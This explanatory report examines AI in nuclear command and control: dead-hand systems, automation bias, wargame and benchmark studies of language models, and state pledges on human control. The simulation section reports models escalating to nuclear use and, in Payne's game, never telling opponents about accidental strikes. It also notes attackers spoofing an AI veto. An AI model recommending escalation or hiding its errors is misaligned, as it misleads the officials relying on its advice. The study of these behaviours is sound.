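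People still had a part in the last step. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes an account from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. In it, duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets once three conditions were met: higher authority had given permission in advance, seismic sensors had registered nuclear strikes, and all communications had been lost. The rockets would then transmit the launch signal to missiles in their silos. A retired Russian general, Viktor Yesin, has said that Perimeter is functioning and has improved, but Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what he meant by either word.

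Hoffman told ABC News that the officers were a "human firewall", and that people disagree about how well it would have worked. Some expect that soldiers drilled to obey would have launched without hesitation, and others that they would have deliberated. Even officers who wanted to deliberate would have had little information, because they would face the decision only if they could no longer reach anyone.

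Perimeter as Hoffman describes it therefore has a human in the loop twice, when leaders switch it on and when the officers launch. A fully automatic version would have one only when leaders switch it on. Its government could still say that a person had decided to use nuclear weapons, which would be true in the sense that the person gave a conditional order. British prime ministers do something similar when they write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. A commander who opens the letter can still judge whether the facts fit it, while an automatic system can only test whether its sensor readings meet the conditions its designers chose.

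People seem to control whether the system is switched on, but not whether it launches. For instance, a nuclear accident near a command centre could cause an explosion and cut communications without an attack. Designers could make the permission expire every few hours unless leaders renewed it, so that the system would not stay on after the crisis if someone forgot to switch it off. But if the leaders were killed, they could not renew the permission, and the system might lapse in the situation it was built for.

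### When software can only say no

An AI that may cancel a launch but not order one satisfies any definition of human control that covers only the decision to launch. It cannot start a war, and it might stop one that began with a false alarm. Someone whose main fear is accidental war could reasonably prefer it to a system with no AI.

The veto still takes a decision away from people. It strengthens the "never" part of the always/never requirement but weakens the "always" part. If it wrongly cancelled one genuine order in a hundred, an attacker would gain almost nothing, since the other 99 would still go through. But an attacker who could trigger the veto at will, by feeding it false data or altering its software, could disarm the whole force without destroying any missiles. Even an unfounded rumour that this was possible might tempt a rival to strike first.

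If a person can override the veto, people keep control over starting and stopping, and the AI's veto becomes a warning to check the decision again. The state then has to decide how long an override should take. A slow override uses up decision time, but officers may start using a fast one out of habit. Definitions of human control that mention only the order to launch don't address this choice, although some official pledges do cover ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

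### How often people follow wrong advice

In all four cases, the person's role helps only if people use the software's advice well. They can fail by trusting it too much (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recall two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and were caused partly by faults in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems. Established practice had favoured the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite error in 1988, when the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

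Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

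Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that explanation, but background in AI and the other traits they measured accounted for very little of the variation in who changed their answers.

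Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, since someone who replaces a wrong answer with a right one has used the advice well. The average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice identifications right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and analysed responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

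Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. The cadets did better than the public by both measures.

The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. However, the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with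 the AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is what such training should produce. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

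### From a survey to a nuclear crew

Neither experiment can give an error rate for a nuclear crew. The participants worked alone, their mistakes had no consequences, and the task took seconds. Officers in a warning centre have colleagues, procedures and years of practice, and they know what a mistake could do. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, while time pressure can make them rely on algorithms more. Both influences would be strong in a nuclear alarm, and a survey cannot establish which would be stronger.

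The experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer whose screen shows a track already labelled "missile" never forms a separate first opinion, and may find the label harder to doubt. Reliability is another difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that had been right every day for ten years might therefore be harder to question than an adviser that was wrong in half of the trials.

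Neither study tested the failure in the filtering case, where someone fails to act because the software raised no alert. Psychologists call this an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Researchers could study them by giving crews in a simulator a stream of raw reports and a summary that omits an important one, then counting how many crews go back to the reports. The experiment could also test how people behave in teams and under orders to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior commanders, rather than the operators' biases, would be to blame for such orders.

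### Necessary, but perhaps not enough

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation in Washington. The specialists included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "just the first necessary step".

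The interviews illustrate that conclusion more than they test it, because NTI's scientific advisers had already raised the concern that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient", and the researchers set out to find risks that the principle did not cover. Shaw and colleagues say that their report is not a consensus, and they attribute views to "several" interviewees or to one, without giving counts. Most of the interviewees were American, so the study provides little evidence of how officials in Moscow or Beijing see the problem.

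A president could keep full authority over nuclear decisions and still lose control of them. Several interviewees worried about "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary could use deception or attacks on sensors to make the president believe in an attack that was not happening, doubt a real one, or doubt that American forces could respond.

One interviewee worried that a president might assume many people had worked on a detailed, polished briefing, as was once the case, when a language model had written it. Military staffs may also be getting much smaller. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A smaller staff may make fewer clerical mistakes, but it also has far fewer people who could notice that something is wrong.

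Shaw and colleagues also describe ways AI could improve a leader's information. One is a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would have to agree before a warning went forward. This would catch an error made by only one model but not an error common to them all, as with two sensors that share a program.

### Will leaders keep the decision anyway?

Some specialists think the debate about machines launching nuclear weapons is a distraction. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely ever to hand the launch decision to a machine. Political leaders have an obvious reason not to, since they would be surrendering their greatest power to software that a subordinate or an enemy might alter.

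In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire says the initial decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. But he calls a ban on all AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. A broad ban would rule out tools that might catch a false alarm.

This argument is persuasive about the launch decision, but a leader still makes that decision in both the five-minute case and the filtering case. AI Frontiers itself expects AI to make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that ruling out independent AI control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

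People also disagree about which earlier steps matter. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes planning among the areas where AI could help, provided that people still use their own judgement in critical decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball warns that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. His case is stronger when time is short, because a president with minutes to choose can do little more than pick from existing plans.

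Even when a human makes the launch decision, that human can be deciding less. The other official in the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, imagines a president approving a single option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets without further approval. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way today. McGuire adds that once nuclear weapons are in use, AI might be making many decisions, possibly including whether to use more of them. But if the first strike is small, those later decisions will determine whether the war stays small, so human control may matter as much then as at the start.

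### The case for automatic retaliation

Supporters of automatic retaliation can argue that it removes a reason to attack. If a rival believes that killing a country's leaders would prevent retaliation, a surprise strike on the capital may look worthwhile, but much less so if the missiles will launch anyway. The introduction to the ChinaTalk interview says that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. That might be true if Russian leaders were less confident than American leaders that a successor and a working radio link would survive.

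A government could also use automation to make its threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but fear would not stop an automated system from launching. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines this idea with a survey experiment in which 800 British citizens read about a Russian nuclear threat. For about half of them, the threat was described as automated. Such a survey can measure whether automation makes the public more willing to give way, but not how often the automated system would fire by mistake.

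Neither argument fits Perimeter very well, because a system can deter or threaten only people who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Hoffman told ABC News that its purpose was to take pressure off ageing leaders by giving them more time. A leader who expects to be killed within minutes has to launch on warning or risk never retaliating. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was real.

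The strongest argument for automatic retaliation is that it could make accidental war less likely by persuading leaders to wait when they receive a warning. Suppose a crisis brings a 1 per cent chance of a convincing false warning, and a leader without such a system would launch on half of these warnings. The chance of accidental war is then 0.5 per cent. If the system persuaded the leader to wait every time, it would reduce the danger as long as its own chance of firing by mistake during the crisis was below 0.5 per cent. A system that requires actual explosions before it fires might meet that limit, since sunlight on clouds or a research rocket could not set it off.

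NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless describes using AI for automated retaliatory launch as highly risky and recommends avoiding it. Nobody can test a complete system under the conditions of a nuclear war, so its builders could not show that it met the limit. The benefit also depends entirely on the leader waiting, because a leader who switched the system on and still launched on warning would add the machine's errors to the human ones.

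## What simulated crises show about advice from language models

Even if a leader keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons, a language model may have helped write the advice they read. There is no public record of such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers place models in simulated crises and record which actions the models select.

Rivera and colleagues tested language models in 2024 in a wargame among fictional countries. According to the summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Later studies have given newer models more demanding tasks.

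### Three models play nuclear leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had the larger army.

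The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance and a feared first strike. Four had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other three could run for up to 40. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten nuclear ones. Payne measured escalation by giving each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values.

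No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After nuclear threats or strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and usually avoided nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and in all eight its actions reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the player was also told that its nation or government faced destruction.

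Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the game replaced that action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident was informed that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one, although the prompts invited it to. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Their silence is troubling for anyone hoping that models would help to clear up a false alarm, but the game also gave players a reason to stay silent, because looking reckless could frighten the other side.

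### What the 95 per cent counts

The 95 per cent figure that made Payne's study famous is a share of games, 20 out of 21. The paper uses it for two different results. The first column of this table separates them from other possible counts.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side signalled possible nuclear use | 21 of 21 |
| Games in which both sides did | 20 of 21 |
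| Games with an action valued at 450 or more ("tactical use") | 20 of 21 |
| Games with an action valued at 850 or more ("strategic threat") | 16 of 21 |
| Players that took an action valued at 450 or more, counting each side of each game | 32 of 42 |
| Times a player reached full-scale nuclear war | 3, of which 1 was deliberate |

Even the "tactical use" count of 20 games may include some in which no one fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the actions valued above 450 are threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850) and preparing a strategic strike as a final warning (950). A player that made one of these threats without firing anything would still count as having used a tactical weapon.

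The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the totals also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule then escalated. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. The post objects that accidents could only make an action more severe, so they biased the results toward escalation.

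A type of action can appear in most games even if it makes up a small share of decisions. The average game contained about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 9 per cent chance of being valued at 450 or more, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one such action. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, but the forum post gives a similar rate from Payne's chart, where even the most aggressive model took such actions at most 11 per cent of the time.

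Press coverage mixed up these counts. The headline of a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling, but in the same release Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical use. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reported that at least one weapon was fired in 20 of 21 matches. AI Frontiers wrote that models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which readers could easily take to mean 95 per cent of decisions.

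Some reporting errors made the models look more restrained than they were. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75 per cent of games, but that figure is close to the share of players that used tactical weapons, not the share of games. It also reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out war, although Gemini had.

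### A benchmark of single decisions

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on separate questions instead of a continuing game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They put each prompt to each model five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

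The benchmark has no correct answers. It measures how often a model chooses each option, giving every scenario equal weight.

| Subject and number of scenarios | Options | Range across the eight models | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation (76) | No escalation; threat or use of conventional force; threat or use of nuclear force | Nuclear threat or use: 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) | 43% |
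| Arms control (25) | Cooperate with an agreement or not | Refusal: 41% (ERNIE) to 72% (GLM) | 65% |
| Non-proliferation (25) | No, middle or high intervention against another state's nuclear programme | High intervention: under 1% (Claude) to 9% (DeepSeek) | 63% |
| Proliferation (25) | Pursue nuclear weapons or not | Pursuit: 0% to 1% | 99% |

Almost all the answers counted as escalation were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. A model's behaviour on one subject also poorly predicted its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

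The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. For 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. The figure was 42 per cent for DeepSeek and 13 per cent for Gemini. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

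To test the effect of wording, the researchers added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, these sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. When the second sentence raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

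Changing the country had a larger effect. In otherwise identical situations, an average of 31 per cent of the models' answers were nuclear when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some openly threaten early use. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so the models may be drawing on what they learned about each country's policy.

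The benchmark used only English prompts, and language may also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the benchmark, and seems far more aggressive in the tournament. Part of the difference arises because the tournament counts games and the benchmark counts answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use in each answer would choose it at least once in 31 independent answers about 47 per cent of the time. The benchmark's low rates are therefore less reassuring than they look for a crisis in which staff consult a model repeatedly. The rest of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since Payne's players faced an opponent, had a history with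 it and could win.

### Comparisons with human players

Neither study included human players, so neither can show that models are more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with people, in a wargame without nuclear options about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises them as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes weaker wording from them, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario.

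*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models' choices with those of human participants over two rounds of geopolitical simulations. Several models scored above 0.5 for agreement with the humans in the first round, but agreement fell to between about 0.16 and 0.33 in the second. The samples were small, with 63 observations in the first round and 45 in the second. Agreement was highest in a scenario about wildfires and lowest in one about competition in the Arctic. If the pattern holds more widely, a model that matches expert judgement on the first day of a crisis could move away from it as the crisis develops, and a single-question test would miss this.

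A model that disagrees with people is not necessarily wrong, and human players in a wargame do not face the consequences of a nuclear war either. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human behaviour in a crisis, and that games between models provide data only about language models. They think models are better used to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses and analyse notes after a game.

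### How far the results apply outside the game

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. On each turn, territory generally moved towards the side that had chosen the more severe action, and a lead of five points won the game. Deaths did not count towards victory. Full-scale nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a player could launch it and win. A concession usually meant losing ground. The scoring probably explains much of why no model ever made one, a result Payne finds puzzling.

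The prompts pushed in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed these instructions was playing the game as instructed. It could still be dangerous as an adviser, because a frightened official might describe a real crisis in similar terms. But the result shows how the model responds to that description, not what it would recommend if given the underlying evidence and asked what was happening.

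Some results can also come from limiting models to a fixed list of options. In the benchmark, a model could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message to the other side. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The high refusal rates for arms control are therefore probably due in part to making models choose between yes and no, which diplomats rarely have to do.

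A real government also has people who can object. In Payne's game, one model played the roles of the intelligence service, the general staff and the leader. The officials who confer with an American president might question a recommendation or notice that it relied on a single report. They do not always prevent mistakes, but a simulation without them cannot show how often they would.

Panda and Reddie suggest another reason for the models' behaviour. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express more of their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This is plausible, but it does not explain why models that presumably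 learned from much of the same literature behaved so differently from one another.

Some of the escalation may be easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two changes that users could make without much expertise. The test was a 14-day wargame with 27 possible actions. It used only one small model without safety training, so the changes may not work as well on other models. Users may also be able to make a model less cautious just as easily.

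The models are also ageing. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, nine months before Payne published, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The exact percentages probably no longer apply to the models a military could buy today. Newer models might be more restrained or more effective at pursuing victory, and only new tests could show which.

The evidence that models give unstable advice is more useful than the evidence that they are aggressive, because it depends less on the game being realistic. A staff officer can get a different answer by asking the same question twice, even outside a game. If a small change in the question still produced a different recommendation, switching off the model's random choice between words would only hide the problem.

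### Advice that reaches a leader indirectly

AI Frontiers objects that these studies assume a situation that will not happen. It argues that leaders would keep the launch decision and would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. It adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Payne (2026) accepts part of this in *Shall we play a game?*, writing, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." But he says models are starting to support human strategists, and he expects militaries to use them soon in combat decisions at lower levels of escalation.

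The objection is convincing for a president who asks a chatbot whether to launch, but much weaker for a junior officer who asks for five ways to respond to a blockade, weeks before anyone has mentioned nuclear weapons. The officer deletes one option, a colonel combines two others, and the leader eventually chooses from what remains. The leader has not blindly followed anyone's advice, but if the model tends to include a nuclear threat or leave out a negotiated pause, that tendency could persist through every later stage of human review.

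Differences in how models treat countries could also affect decisions through forecasts. The benchmark asked models what a country should do, so it did not measure their predictions. But if the same difference appeared in predictions, a model asked what North Korea is likely to do next would describe a nuclear threat as more likely than it would for another state in the same position. That might be accurate, but if it were exaggerated, a later false alarm would seem more believable.

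No study has yet shown a military staff passing a model's tendencies on to its commander in this way. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether these tendencies change the decisions people make. One experiment would give several planning teams the same crisis, let half of them use a model, and compare the options each team sent to its commander. Researchers could then see whether the teams with a model proposed more nuclear threats or fewer options for waiting.

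## What states have said about AI and nuclear weapons

Governments have said much more about who may order a nuclear strike than about how software may influence the advice that leads to the order. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), plus India and Pakistan. It has none from Israel or North Korea. The factsheet describes a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop, without agreed definitions, limits or guidelines for what AI may do.

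The texts differ mainly in what people are meant to control. Only the American defence act is law, and it binds nobody outside the United States.

| Date | Parties | What people are to control | Legal force | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, Britain, France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge | Which actions are critical |
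| October 2022 | US | The same, for starting and for ending nuclear use | National policy | What "in the loop" means for information |
| November 2024 | US, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political, in separate statements | Everything before and after the decision |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | US law, worded as a statement of policy | Which actions count |
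| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" | National policy | Which systems are relevant |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly (118 states in favour) | NC3 systems | Not binding | "Control", "oversight" and AI |
| 2026 | Russia, in its NPT report | The field of nuclear weapons, where human judgement plays a "decisive role" | National policy | What makes a role decisive |
| October 2026 | India | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | National policy | How software may inform the decision |
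| November 2026 | US, China | "Major military actions" (US account); AI in general (Chinese account) | Reported understanding | "Major", and whether nuclear use has its own rule |
| December 2026 | 75 states at the nuclear ban treaty's review conference | Nuclear weapons, entirely | Political appeal to states that stayed away | How far human control reaches into warning and advice |

### Pledges about information

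The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers earlier steps than most of the others, because it applies to actions "critical" to "informing" a decision as well as to carrying it out. Even if a president decided alone, the pledge could be broken if software had discarded a radar report that contradicted the alarm. That would depend on whether discarding the report counted as "critical", a term each government can interpret for itself. Using a classifier to label one satellite image among thousands may not be critical on a quiet day, but it could become so in a crisis.

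Two months earlier, Britain had used looser language in its defence AI strategy, promising "human political control" of nuclear weapons regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. A government could keep that promise while putting AI almost anywhere in the command chain, as long as ministers remained in charge.

American policy still calls for human involvement in informing nuclear decisions, but its wording has changed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all the critical actions behind a decision to start or end nuclear use. In May 2026, the Trump administration's report to the NPT review conference promised one "in all cases" for informing and carrying out such decisions, but no longer mentioned critical actions. The new wording could mean only that a person takes part somewhere in the process, rather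 than at each critical step. Nothing suggests that the administration meant to loosen the policy, and officials do not draft diplomatic reports as carefully as contracts. But a rival could not learn from either version whether a classifier's warning could reach the president without a person checking it.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has since 2012 considered a human to be "in the loop" when an operator must select and authorise the targets that a weapon engages. This definition gives no guidance on what a human in the loop would have to do in a warning assessment or an intelligence briefing, because neither involves selecting targets.

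In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects human steps taken after the decision, such as two people acting together at the weapon. The act does not specify how many human actions are required or where, so an inspector would not know what to look for.

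In 2024, the REAIM summit on responsible military AI in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the three allies' phrase about informing and executing. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the states that endorsed it. Pakistan has also told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle, but it did not describe how its own command system meets the principle.

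### The decision, or the systems behind it

*U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told journalists he would welcome a statement from China and Russia similar to the three-state pledge, preferably within the group of five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on shorter wording when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

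Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, which draws on Reuters, reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The agreement therefore rests on two matching summaries, and the report mentions no signed document. It was still the first step of its kind between the US and China on nuclear arms and AI, subjects on which they had made little progress. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions.

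The Lima statement leaves out the words "informing and executing". A state could therefore use AI for sensor processing, forecasting, planning and drafting options without contradicting the statement, as long as a person made the final decision.

A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that contain AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. Its preamble quotes the Lima statement and the 2022 formula, but credits the formula only to France and Britain.

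The difference matters most for AI that has no direct role in launching nuclear weapons. The next table applies the three wordings to some uses of AI. These readings are illustrative, and the governments concerned might dispute them.

| Use of AI | Biden–Xi statement | 2022 three-state pledge | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles with no human order | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
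| Software in a warning centre discards a radar report that contradicts an alarm | Allowed | Excluded if the report is critical and no person is involved | Excluded if nobody oversees what it discards |
| An intelligence office outside nuclear command has a language model draft an assessment for the president | Allowed | Excluded if the assessment is critical and no person is involved | Not covered |
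| Software on a nuclear radio network cuts off a suspicious sender | Allowed | Excluded if it could stop an order and no person is involved | Excluded if nobody can overrule it |
| Leaders switch on automatic retaliation in a crisis | Unclear | Unclear | Probably excluded |

The Biden–Xi statement clearly excludes only the first of these uses and allows three that at least one of the other texts could exclude. The resolution applies to a set of equipment, whereas the 2022 pledge applies to information from any source. Much of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision is in conventional networks and intelligence agencies. A ban on unsupervised AI that was limited to NC3 would not cover it, but the 2022 wording could if governments took the word "critical" seriously.

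The resolution is stricter than the Lima wording about automatic retaliation. It requires people to maintain control, which they could not do if a retaliation system kept operating after an attack had killed everyone able to switch it off. The Lima wording has no such requirement, so switching the system on in advance might satisfy it.

How much a pledge demands depends on the degree of control it requires as well as its scope, and the resolution sets no minimum degree of human control. Having one general in overall charge of the network might count as human oversight of all of it, including a filter that nobody had examined for years. Switzerland voted for the text but said that it did not take account of what is specific to ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, and that it was not concrete enough about how the follow-up should proceed.

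### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mexico introduced the draft after consultations that began in July 2025. The UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. Mexico told the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025, the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

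No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, calls this unsurprising but says the resolution created a platform for further talks.

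Some states opposed even putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year. The paragraph that does this contains no commitment about weapons or software. The Assembly voted on it separately, and the result was 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

The United States, Britain and France explained their opposition in a joint statement delivered by France, *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their 2022 pledge. Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favour. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

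A complaint about balance therefore does not fully explain why the three allies voted against a text that quotes their own formula. The scope of the demand, which extends from "critical" actions to whole NC3 systems, may have mattered more. Their statement does not mention scope, so this is an inference.

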